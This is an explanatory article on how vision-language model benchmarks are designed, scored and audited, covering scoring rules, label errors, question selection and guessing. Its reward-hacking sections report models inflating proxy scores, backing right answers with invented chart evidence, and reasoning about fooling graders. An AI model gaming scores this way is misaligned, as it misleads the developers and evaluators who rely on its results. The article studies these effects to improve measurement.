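# Measuring vision-language models: how benchmarks are built and how they can be gamed

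## Vision-language models, benchmarks and reward hacking

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A user can give it a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a line chart and ask when sales peaked. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Developers use benchmarks to compare VLMs and to choose between versions of their own. Reward hacking means raising an automatic score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, and benchmark scores can be inflated in much the same way.

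### How an image becomes input for a language model

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns the image into lists of numbers called vectors. A small connecting network converts these vectors into input for a language model, which writes the answer.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the image and patch sizes for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors known as visual tokens. A projection then gives them the same length as the vectors the language model uses for pieces of words. Each visual token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so the averaging can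 lose details such as thin lines and small axis labels.

After that step, the language model processes images and text in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) says that in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token" (an embedding is the vector that represents a token). The model then generates its answer one token at a time, using everything in the context.

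Developers often build a vision-language model (VLM) by adding vision to an existing language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's team started from its Qwen3 language models and at first trained only the connecting network, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar data. It then trained the vision encoder, connecting network and language model together on roughly two trillion more tokens. The newer Qwen3.5 was trained natively on mixed text, image and video tokens, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes. Either way, the VLM contains a strong language model with a large store of facts, and nothing in the design forces its answers to depend on the visual tokens.

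A model can answer some visual questions from the text alone. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a model can answer from what it learned about appliances. A model can answer other questions by guessing the most common answer. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". A non-visual shortcut is any pattern in the text or answers that makes the image unnecessary. A model's blind score is the score it gets when the image is removed and the text is left unchanged.

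Models have long been able to answer some benchmark questions about images without seeing the images. VQA, an influential 2015 benchmark of free-form questions about images, already included results for models that received only the question, and researchers also tested a language-only model on its 2017 successor. Later questions were harder and more like exam questions. MMMU, from 2023, draws on university-level material in many subjects, which suits a model trained on a wide range of text. In a test by Brown and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. In response to this weakness, two 2024 benchmarks, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, excluded questions that text-only models could answer.

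### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark consists of its items, an answer format, a scoring rule, and a method for combining individual results into one number. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) specifies all four for 100 questions about professional charts such as survival curves and wind maps.

Each item in *Chartography* contains a chart, a question, a reference answer, a label for the field and a note on where the chart came from. For 51 items, the reference answer includes a range because nobody can read the chart exactly. For a wind-speed map, for instance, the answer may be 150 mph, with a range of 140–150 mph. The model answers in free text and has no tools for zooming or calculating.

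For the scoring, a judge model (a language model or VLM used to grade another model's answers) compares the final answer with the reference and its range. It never receives the chart, so it cannot replace the expert's reading with its own. An answer in several parts earns credit only if every part is right. Each model answers each question 20 times, and the score is the percentage of all these attempts that pass:

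$$\hat S = \frac{100}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{it}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items (100), $T$ is the number of attempts per item (20), and $r_{it}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ on item $i$ passes and 0 if it fails. The best of 30 model configurations reached 45.0%, whereas leading models score 80–90% on older chart benchmarks. Part of this gap is due to how the questions were selected, since Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least one leading model had failed it in a meaningful way. A score of 45% describes a model's performance on these items under this rule, not its general ability to read charts.

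### One chart question, scored in three ways

Scoring rules check answers against a known answer, compare them in pairs, or grade them by rubric. Answers to one question in *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) can be scored in all three ways. The question, about a line chart of opinions on Brazil's economy, is "What is the peak value of the orange line?" The reference answer is 87.

In an invented example, answer A is "About 85" and answer B is "87. The orange line climbs every year and peaks in the last year shown." The line actually peaks earlier and then falls, so B gives the right number with a false description.

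**Known answer.** Benchmarks for charts commonly accept a number within 5% of the reference. With $y$ for the reference and $\hat y$ for the model's answer, the test is

$$\frac{|y-\hat y|}{|y|}\le 0.05,$$

a rule that *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies to ChartQA. For 87 it accepts anything from 82.65 to 91.35. Both answers get full marks, and B's false description costs it nothing.

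Another ChartQA question about the same chart asks in which year opinions diverged most. The reference answer is 2015, and the rule's 5% tolerance allows an error of about a hundred years, so "1950" would pass. *EvoChart* (2024) points out this flaw, and *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years.

In **pairwise comparison**, a person or a judge model sees both answers and picks the better one, without giving either a mark. A statistical model such as Bradley-Terry then turns many wins and losses into one strength rating per VLM. B looks more precise and thorough, so a judge who does not study the chart will probably choose it. Supplying the reference answer may not help. *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (2025) covers judging with and without a reference, but the reference in this example is just "87", which would only strengthen the case for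 B.

**Rubric.** A rubric is a list of criteria for one item. A judge marks each as met or unmet, and a formula combines the results. *V-Rubrics* (2026) labels its criteria essential, important, optional or pitfall and attaches positive or negative weights. A small rubric in that style, with weights invented for the example, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
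| Gives a peak within 5% of 87 | +3 | met | met |
| Names the orange line | +1 | unmet | met |
| Misdescribes when or how the line peaks | −2 | unmet | met |
| Total, divided by the 4 positive points | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The 5% rule produces a tie, a hurried pairwise judge prefers B, and the rubric ranks A higher. The rubric ranks them this way only because its writer anticipated the false description and its judge checked the chart. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) anticipates such errors by design, with one group of criteria for basic facts and another for details that current models tend to get wrong, such as axis scales and curve styles.

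### How training raises a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or a judge model gives each answer a score, called the reward. A training step then adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. If three of eight answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.375, so the step makes the three more likely and the other five less likely. Over many steps, the model produces more of whatever tends to accompany a high reward.

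Training can also reinforce parts of an answer that did not contribute to its reward. Under the 5% rule, a training step that makes answer B more likely also makes its false sentence more likely, because the reward applies to the whole answer.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual aim of training on human preferences as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

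where $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $r$ the reward. The last term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. This term restrains a model that has found a flaw in the reward, but it does not repair the flaw.

The reward in the formula is nearly always a proxy reward, an easy-to-compute automatic score that stands in for the real goal. People cannot grade every answer during training, and automatic checks tend to cover what is easy to verify, such as a keyword, a format or a matching number. To find out whether training worked, researchers use an oracle, a stronger and more resource-intensive check of answer quality that is kept out of training. Despite its name, an oracle can be wrong. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026)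 use a large VLM as their oracle in the main experiments and acknowledge that it is not a perfect ground truth.

In these terms, reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward without the achievement it was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter formal definition, which requires true performance to fall. The wider definition also covers a model whose reward rises while its ability stays the same, which matters for benchmarks because such a model appears to have improved when it has not. In an example from Yao and colleagues that closely resembles answer B, a model after training gave the correct answer about a chart but supported it with visual evidence that the chart did not contain.

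The term "reward hacking" does not imply an intention to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that early learning programs found high-scoring tricks more or less by accident and that training then reinforced them. He also documents recent models that reason explicitly about how to fool a grader, so reward hacking is no longer always accidental.

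All three types of scoring can supply a training reward. A program can check responses against known answers, a reward model trained on pairwise preferences can score new responses, and a judge model can apply a rubric. The Qwen3-VL team used fixed rules for some tasks and judge models with reference answers for others.

### Three pressures on a score

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability even if nobody trains on the benchmark. A developer who makes many variants of a model and keeps the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck. For example, if ten variants would each get 40% of similar questions right in the long run, and each is tested once on 100 items, the best will score about 47% on average, assuming their errors are independent. In practice, variants of one model fail on many of the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the highest score still tends to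 overstate ability.

Training on data that resembles the benchmark has a stronger effect. This differs from contamination, where the training data contains the benchmark's own questions or answers. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions made by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. The higher score is weak evidence of better visual understanding, since the model could gain almost as much from the text alone, though it may still have used the video when it had one.

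A model is optimized most directly for a scoring rule when that rule is used as the training reward. Choosing among ten variants of a model uses the score ten times. In one of the training sets used by Yao and colleagues, the model answered 649 questions eight times each in each of five passes through the data. That makes about 26,000 scored answers, each of which nudges the model towards what the rule rewards. When they rewarded only the format of answers to chart questions, the reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold.

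Large developers also encounter reward hacking. The Qwen3-VL team trained models to inspect images with tools, rewarding correct final answers and coherent reasoning. Early versions tended to make a single tool call regardless of what the task required. The team then added a reward for matching an estimate of how many calls the task needed, which addresses that shortcut but is also a proxy.

Because the rule accepts a right answer however the model reached it, it can be fair at first and become misleading under such pressure. Suppose an untouched model answers 50 of 100 chart questions correctly, 45 by reading the chart and 5 by lucky guesses. A correct answer is then good evidence that the model read the chart, because 90% of its correct answers came from reading. Now suppose training teaches the model to guess 25 answers correctly from the wording of the questions, while it still reads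 the chart in the same 45 cases. The score rises to 70, but only 64% of the correct answers now come from reading. A model that had learned to read 20 more charts would also score 70, so telling the two apart takes a second measurement, such as the blind score or an oracle's verdict on the same answers. Wang and colleagues connect this weakening link between score and ability to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that a high proxy reward goes along with real quality early in training, but stops doing so once strong optimisation reaches kinds of answer that the evaluator's own training data hardly covered.

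## Choosing the capability and collecting the questions

A benchmark designer first decides which capability to measure, then finds questions that require it. "Understanding images" covers skills that a model can have separately, such as reading small print and judging which of two cars is nearer. For example, DatBench, a suite that the data company DatologyAI describes in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), sorts 33 existing datasets into nine capabilities.

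| Capability | Example dataset | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | ChartQA | "What is the peak value of the orange line?" |
| Documents | DocVQA | Find the due date on a scanned invoice |
| Scene text | TextVQA | Read the name on a shop front in a street photograph |
| Mathematics and logic | MathVision | Mary writes the numbers from 1 to 30: how often does she write the digit 2? |
| Spatial reasoning | RealWorldQA | Say which of two parked cars is closer to the camera |
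| Grounding | RefCOCO | Draw a box around "the man on the left in the red shirt" |
| Counting | TallyQA | Count the dogs that are lying down |
| Diagrams and tables | AI2D | "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" |
| General questions | VQA-v2 | "What color is the toilet?" |

The ChartQA, MathVision, AI2D and VQA-v2 questions are real, and the other tasks are illustrations in the style of each dataset. Datasets for the same capability can test it in different ways. For instance, descriptions in RefCOCO can mention an object's location, but those in RefCOCO+ may not, so the model has to find the object by its appearance.

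*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, sorting questions from 18 benchmarks into seven capabilities. It makes medicine its own category and puts counting under spatial understanding.

Benchmark categories with different names may measure overlapping skills. When DatologyAI compared scores across its models, results on charts and on general questions had a correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). Grounding and documents had a correlation of −0.29, which DatologyAI reads as a possible conflict between locating things and processing text. Much of that negative correlation may instead come from a formatting problem. Four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generation scored 63–71% on documents and at most 0.5% on grounding. Scores that close to zero suggest that the models gave coordinates in a format the scoring program did not expect.

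The nine capabilities leave out two important uses of VLMs. One is video, which VSI-Bench tests. In video tasks, a model has to combine information from different moments, for example to identify what a man put down before he opened a door. The designer must also decide how many frames the model receives, because a model that gets one frame per second can miss a quick movement.

In screen-use tasks, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "Turn off notifications" and returns the point to click. Longer tasks take a series of clicks and keystrokes. A program can check whether a click landed on the right button, or whether the setting had changed by the end. DatBench includes pictures of mobile screens, but only to test whether the model can read the text in them. DatologyAI lists long videos and operating interfaces among its future additions.

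### Where the questions come from

**Experts and exams.** A designer can commission questions from specialists or take them from existing exams. MathVision uses problems from mathematics competitions, and ChartQAPro uses questions written by experts. Such questions can be difficult and varied, and someone who knows the subject has worked out the answers. However, commissioned questions are expensive, and published exam questions may already be in a model's training data.

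Exams also reward book knowledge. Yuan and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from the text, questions that nearly every model solved, and defective questions. This left only 15.7% of MMMU, the university-level benchmark, but 96.0% of ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be too hard for current models.

**Templates.** A program can write questions from a list of what each scene contains. If the list for a room includes four chairs and one table, the template "How many ___ are in this room?" produces a question about chairs with the answer 4 and another about tables with the answer 1. The program can produce thousands of questions with little effort, and the designer controls exactly what they cover. But the wording is repetitive, and a model can learn patterns in the answers, such as how often the answer is 2 in VSI-Bench.

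Questions generated from templates also inherit every mistake in the object labels. POPE tests whether VLMs report objects that are not there, using questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Its usual version relies on MS COCO, a photograph collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. If an annotator overlooked a dog, the official answer is "no", and a model that correctly answers "yes" is marked wrong. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one POPE question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous answer. A typical ambiguous case is a dining table mostly hidden under plates. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels and found that the ranking of models changed notably.

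A VLM can also write questions and answers, phrasing them naturally and in many languages, and it can sometimes repair old data. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the generating model received an image and an existing transcription of it. The model corrected transcription errors when the image was clear but repeated them when the image was unclear.

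An answer key generated by a model also contains that model's mistakes. In one set from the same project, about 40% of the counting answers had wrong numbers, and the team corrected them by hand. Without that correction, a VLM that counted correctly would have lost points on those questions.

### Finding errors in the answer key

Designers who want a difficult benchmark often keep the questions that current models fail. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the official one is wrong, so selecting questions this way collects mislabelled ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection in which each picture has one of 1,000 labels. People had since relabelled the photographs, so Guo could check the original labels against the new ones. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs, but for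 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 image classifiers got wrong.

Guo writes the relation as

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels at the start, $f$ the share of all pictures that remain after selection, $c$ the share of the mislabelled pictures that remain, and $\theta$ the share of wrong labels among the remaining pictures. Here $f$ is about 3.8%, which makes $c$ about 21%. The selection therefore kept about a fifth of the mislabelled pictures, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

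Guo found a similar pattern in VQA v2, which has ten human answers for each question. He called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten people had given it, though such an answer may still be right. The official answer was disputed for 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions, and for 66% of those that all six tested VLMs failed.

Having people check the questions after they are selected may prevent the problem. AdVQA consists of questions that fooled models, yet only 10.5% of its answers were disputed. After seeing the result, Guo suggested that the rate was low because AdVQA's makers had removed questions that annotators considered invalid.

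Benchmark errors collect among the questions that models fail, so those questions are a good place to look for them. DatologyAI ran 27 VLMs, each with roughly one to ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on its datasets and picked out the questions that every model failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged each question, using the image and the official answer to check for a wrong answer, an ambiguous question or an image with too little detail. Any one of these faults was enough to discard the question, and DatologyAI instructed the judge to reject an answer when in doubt.

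This step removed 13,981 of 460,325 questions, or about 3%, but a much larger share of a few subsets. MME-RealWorld, a collection of detailed real-world images, lost 2,198 of its 5,004 driving questions (43.9%) and 1,342 of its 2,694 video-monitoring questions (49.8%). DatologyAI's introduction gives 42.07% for the driving subset, but in its detailed counts, 42.07% is the rate for the whole spatial group.

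DatologyAI attributes the spatial losses mainly to poor image resolution, but the judge flagged ambiguity more often in the discarded driving questions. It called 94% of them ambiguous and 35% too low in resolution, with some questions in both categories.

The removal rate also depends on how hard a dataset is, because the judge examined only questions that every model had failed. In MMMU-Pro, the judge examined 855 of 1,730 questions and rejected 420, or 24.3% of the dataset. In ChartQA, it examined 57 of 2,500 and rejected 36, or 1.4% of the dataset. ChartQA may contain many more errors among the questions that at least one model was marked as answering correctly.

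Models can be wrong when they check an answer key. Guo tested a stricter method that flagged a label only if two newer models both judged it wrong. On pictures chosen because classifiers had got them wrong, 86% of the flags were correct, but the pair missed about a third of the wrong labels. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people reviewed 127 questions, a sample weighted towards those suspected of being faulty. By majority vote, they judged 15.7% badly annotated or ambiguous, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.4 and 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

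Yuan and colleagues added human reviewers. Of their 23,250 questions, 695 were missed by all 12 models they tested, and the reviewers confirmed a defect in 27.8% of those. DatologyAI's judge rejected a much larger share of the questions it examined, 49% in MMMU-Pro and 86% in the driving subset. The datasets differ, but DatologyAI's smaller models probably failed more questions that were merely hard, which should have lowered the share rejected. The instruction to reject doubtful cases may therefore have removed a good number of valid questions from DatBench. DatologyAI accepts that risk because it has more questions than it needs.

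Yuan and colleagues also looked beyond the questions that every model got wrong. They flagged a question if most of the models' answers matched each other but not the official answer, if the answers were widely scattered, or if the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. Five judge models reviewed the flagged questions, saw one another's verdicts and voted again. Human experts then checked every question that at least three judges had called defective and removed 1,569 in total.

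### When models agree on a different answer

When models agree on an answer other than the official one, it can look like a sign of an error in the answer key. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, searched for such agreement in MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions with four options each. They used the saved answers of InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the readable answers were the same and differed from the official one. On 17 of these, only two models gave a readable answer.

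The audit depends on handling the saved answers carefully. An earlier version of the program filled in some of the models' answers from the answer key and found only 12 such questions.

The 134 questions were most common in the perception categories, with a high of 14.4% in fine-grained perception. The rates in mathematics and reasoning were between 4.4% and 6.8%. This pattern could come from errors in the answer key or from details that all three models tend to misread.

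Models often make the same mistake. When two of the three models both missed the official answer, they chose the same alternative in 64–74% of cases. After Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the answers between questions, the figure fell to 26–27%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models also share wrong answers far more often than expected by chance, and that accurate models do so more often than weak ones. Two related models from Meta, one with vision and one without, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

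Suppose three models all fail 200 questions whose official answers are correct. If each model picked one of the three wrong options at random, all three would agree on about 22 questions. But if each pair of models agrees on 70% of the questions, all three must agree on at least 110. An auditor who treats such agreement as a sign of a wrong official answer would then check at least 110 questions and find no errors.

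The 64–74% figure treats the official answers as correct, so two models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question count as making the same mistake. An auditor therefore cannot use the figure to determine how many of the 134 questions are defective. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for human review but did not carry out that review.

Changing the answer key to match the models would be worse than leaving it alone, because any mistake they share would become the official answer. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever (2026)* warns that designers run this risk when they use agreement between models to define label quality. People have to look at the image and decide whether the official answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the models are mistaken.

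### Keeping the questions that separate models

Even a clean set of questions may be too large to run often. According to a talk cited by DatologyAI, testing took nearly 20% of the computing budget for the later training of OLMo 3, an open language model. Many questions also add little information. Yuan and colleagues found that the 12 models they tested averaged more than 90% correct on 49.7% of their questions.

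DatologyAI therefore scored each question by how well it separates strong models from weak ones. The measure, called the point-biserial correlation, is

$$r_{pb} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

$M_1$ is the average overall score of the models that got the question right, and $M_0$ that of the models that got it wrong. $s$ is the standard deviation of all the models' overall scores, and $p$ is the share of models that got the question right. Here is an invented example with four models:

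| Model and overall score | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, 80% | right | right | right | wrong |
| Q, 70% | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| R, 40% | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| S, 30% | right | wrong | right | right |
| $r_{pb}$ | none | 0.97 | 0 | −0.97 |

For question 2, $M_1$ is 75, $M_0$ is 35 and $s$ is about 20.6, so the result is (40 / 20.6) × 0.5, or 0.97. A designer would keep this question. Question 1 does not separate the models, and success on question 3 is unrelated to overall ability. Weaker models do better on question 4, which may mean that its official answer is wrong or that it tests a real skill the stronger models lack. The correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

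DatBench keeps the questions with the highest values. It also reserves up to 20% of its places for questions that all 27 models failed but the judge approved, because the test would soon be too easy without them. Before the label check and this selection, DatologyAI turned some multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and removed questions that models could answer without the image. It also released DatBench-Full, which skips the final selection.

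For documents, 40% of the questions kept about 90% of the total separating power, measured as the sum of the correlations. The smaller suite runs 13 times as fast on average. On general questions, the range of scores widened from 65–80% to 10–65%.

Choosing questions this way risks fitting the benchmark to the models used for the selection. DatologyAI demonstrated the wider spread on the same 27 models it had used to choose the questions. With so few models, some correlations will also arise by chance. If the models were independent, about 25 of every 1,000 questions unrelated to ability would still show a correlation above 0.38. Many of the 27 are versions of one another, so the real number could be higher.

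Tests on other models have had mixed results. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that a subset chosen using one group of models may not represent the whole benchmark for another group, because models can behave too differently. Two studies of text benchmarks had more encouraging results. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), the selected questions gave three new models the same ranks as the full benchmarks did in mathematics, and changed their ranks by about one place on other benchmarks. All three models came from one family and differed greatly in size, which makes them easy to rank. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Agreement was above 0.97 on three benchmarks, but only 0.72–0.75 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

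Preserving a ranking is also a fairly easy test. DatologyAI found that even random subsets quickly reproduced the order of its 27 models, because the large ones were so much better than the small ones. A harder test is whether the chosen questions can separate new models of similar strength. A designer can check this by selecting questions with one group of models and measuring the spread of their scores on another group from different developers. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) chooses text questions from their wording alone, which avoids dependence on particular models but ignores which questions have separated models before.

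DatologyAI expects the most useful questions to change as models grow and proposes recomputing the selection periodically. Each new edition would be a different test, so a developer would have to rerun older models on it before claiming progress over them.

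## Choosing the answer format and the scoring rule

After choosing the questions, the designer decides what form answers take and which ones count as correct. If each question has a known answer, a program can do most of the marking. Any rule it applies will accept some answers that the model reached by luck or by a shortcut, and reject some correct ones. Changing the rule can move the same model's score by tens of points.

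### Multiple choice and guessing

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because the program only compares a letter with the answer key. The main error is credit for guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times \tfrac14 = 0.55.$$

If every unknown answer really is a random guess, a designer can work backwards from accuracy $a$ and the number of options $N$ to the share of known answers, $k$:

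$$k = \frac{a - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}.$$

On four-option questions, the correction for guessing converts an accuracy of 55% to 40%, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. The correction overestimates this share when the model can rule out some options on the other questions. If the same model eliminates two wrong options on each of those questions and guesses between the remaining two, it scores 70%, which the formula converts to 60%.

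Guessing also adds noise. In a test of 100 questions with 60 random guesses, the guesses add 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so two models with the same knowledge can easily score five points apart.

Guessing becomes a bigger problem when a designer pools several models or several attempts. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* gives the chance that at least one of $M$ random guessers correctly answers a question with $N$ options as $1-(1-1/N)^M$. With four options and five guessers, that is 76%. With 27 guessers, the number of models DatologyAI tested, it is above 99.9%. A designer therefore learns almost nothing about a four-option question from the fact that at least one of those models got it right.

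Multiple choice rejects fewer correct answers, but it can still reject one when the correct option is missing or badly worded, or when the model writes out the right answer and the scoring program accepts only a letter.

### Asking again with the options rotated

Circular evaluation, which the 2024 benchmark MMBench uses, asks a question once for each rotation of its options and gives credit only if all the answers are right. A random guesser passes all four rotations of a four-option question once in 256 tries, so the model in the example would score

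$$0.40 + 0.60 \times \left(\tfrac14\right)^4 \approx 0.402.$$

This result assumes that the guesses are independent. Circular evaluation removes the credit for guesses that depend on chance or position, but not for those that depend on the wording. A model that always picks C when it is unsure gets nothing for those questions, because the correct answer moves. But a model that answers "white" whenever a question asks about the colour of a toilet will pick "white" in every position. If all its guesses are consistent in this way and a quarter of them are right, its score stays at 55%.

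Requiring a correct answer in all four rotations also penalizes occasional mistakes. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time, independently in each rotation, gets credit for it only 81% of the time. Testing every rotation requires four times as many answers.

DatologyAI compared plain and circular scores for its 27 models. Weak models often had a plain accuracy of 20–30% and a circular score near zero, while the two scores were closer for strong models. DatologyAI concludes that the weak models have almost no real ability on these questions. Circular scores also rose faster than plain ones, but simple guessing would produce that pattern. If circular evaluation removes all the guesses, each extra point of plain accuracy corresponds to 1.33 points of circular score, and the two meet at 100%. Departures from that line would be more informative, because models above it are probably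 guessing from content and models below it are probably making occasional slips.

### Removing the options altogether

DatologyAI also turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones where it could. The VLM answered in its own words, and the language model Qwen3-30B judged whether the answer meant the same as the official one. On AI2D, the set of school science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

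The loss of lucky guesses explains only part of this 37-point fall. AI2D questions have four options. If the models guessed at random whenever they could not answer, the correction formula implies that they could answer 70.1% of the questions without guessing, and that guessing added 7.5 points. If the open-ended score is instead an exact measure of what they could answer, that share was 40.5%, and random guesses on the rest would have added 14.9 points. These two estimates leave 22 to 30 points unexplained.

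Ruling out wrong options could explain part of the fall. But even a model that eliminated two options on every question it failed in the open format would reach only about 70%. Some of the fall must also come from questions where the models recognised the right answer among the options, or where correct answers were marked wrong in the open format.

Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, but it is still a skill. A student who can't name a part of a flower may still pick the right name from four options. DatologyAI argues that open questions are closer to how people use VLMs. This is true of most conversations, but less true when, for example, a factory inspector uses a VLM to assign each fault to one of five fixed categories.

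Removing the options can also change the question. For example, a question about a food web might be "What would happen if the frogs disappeared?", with "There would be more grasshoppers" as the official answer. Without the options, a model could answer that the snakes would go hungry, which is equally true, but a judge comparing that with the official answer would reject it.

DatologyAI does not divide the fall among these causes. It says that models with over 80% on multiple choice lost less, but reports that the strongest of them lost nearly 35 points, which is close to the average. A designer could find the causes by sampling questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. People would then sort the rejected answers into real errors, correct answers worded differently, and valid answers to a question that had become too vague.

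Some datasets have to stay multiple choice. In LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles, the options are pictures, so a model that answers in text cannot produce them. DatologyAI also kept the options in MMBench and MME-RealWorld, because many of their questions do not make clear what kind of answer is wanted. Some MME-RealWorld questions require counting in a scene with very many objects. It would be unreasonable to expect an exact count, so the options test whether the model can tell tens from hundreds.

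### Matching short answers

For open questions, the simplest rule accepts only the reference text. A looser one accepts any response that contains it. A judge model can compare meanings instead. These invented answers give the due date on an invoice, where the reference is "12 March 2024":

| Answer | Identical text | Contains the reference | Careful judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 March 2024" | accepted | accepted | accepted |
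| "It is due on 12 March 2024." | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| "2024-03-12" | rejected | rejected | accepted |
| "12 March 2024 or 12 April 2024" | rejected | accepted | rejected |

Exact matching suits answers with one natural form, such as a serial number. Designers usually loosen it by ignoring capitals, punctuation and words such as "the". Looser matching can introduce other errors. In datasets of text in street scenes, DatologyAI had to allow for partial matches that could earn credit for a model that had not seen the image. A judge model handles different wordings best, but it also makes mistakes, and its scores may change between versions.

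### Finding the answer in the response

Even in a multiple-choice test, a program has to find the chosen letter in a response before it can mark the answer. Degtiarev and colleagues measured how much this step matters by marking the same saved MMStar answers with a parser, a small program that looks for an option letter, and with gpt-4o-mini, a language model that read the whole response.

The two methods agreed on every answer from InternVL3-8B and Ristretto-3B. They disagreed on 229 answers from gpt-5-nano, which Degtiarev and colleagues attribute to the model answering about 10% of questions in prose. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the parser failed on only 154 of the model's answers in the normal run. The other disagreements may come from the run without images, where the parser failed on 67.5% of answers.

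The change of method had a small effect on the audit as a whole. Degtiarev and colleagues had sorted the 1,500 questions by how much the image helped, and the change moved 122 of them to a different category. Many of these moves cancelled out, so no category's share changed by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The effect on one model's score can be larger. Suppose gpt-5-nano were right 60% of the time, whether or not the parser could read its answer. Counting the 154 unreadable answers as wrong would lower its score to 53.8%. Leaving them out would keep it at 60%, but a model could then score higher if its unreadable answers were mostly on hard questions. A fair report includes each model's share of unreadable answers and how they were counted.

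Parsers can also give credit by mistake. One that takes the first standalone capital letter would extract A from "A close look at the chart suggests D" and mark the response correct if the answer was A. A parser made for one format may also be useless for another. When Degtiarev and colleagues tried theirs on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes-or-no questions, it could not extract any answers.

### Numbers and partial credit for near misses

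The 5% rule for charts treats an answer that is 6% off in the same way as one that is ten times too large. Mean relative accuracy, which VSI-Bench uses for its numerical questions, gives credit in steps:

$$\mathrm{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta\in\{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right].$$

Here $y$ is the reference, $\hat y$ is the model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The rule applies ten tests, with permitted errors from 50% down to 5%. If a table is 200 cm long and the model answers 176 cm, the error is 12%. The answer passes eight of the tests and scores 0.8, but it would score 0 under the 5% rule.

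For small counts, exact matching is safer than the formula, which rewards low answers. If there are three chairs and the model answers "2", the error is 33% and it scores 0.4, but if there are two and it answers "3", the error is 50% and it scores 0. A model that assigns equal probability to two and three can expect 0.7 for answering "2" and only 0.5 for answering "3". In VSI-Bench, where "2" is already the best guess, always answering "2" also gets 0.4 for every scene with three objects.

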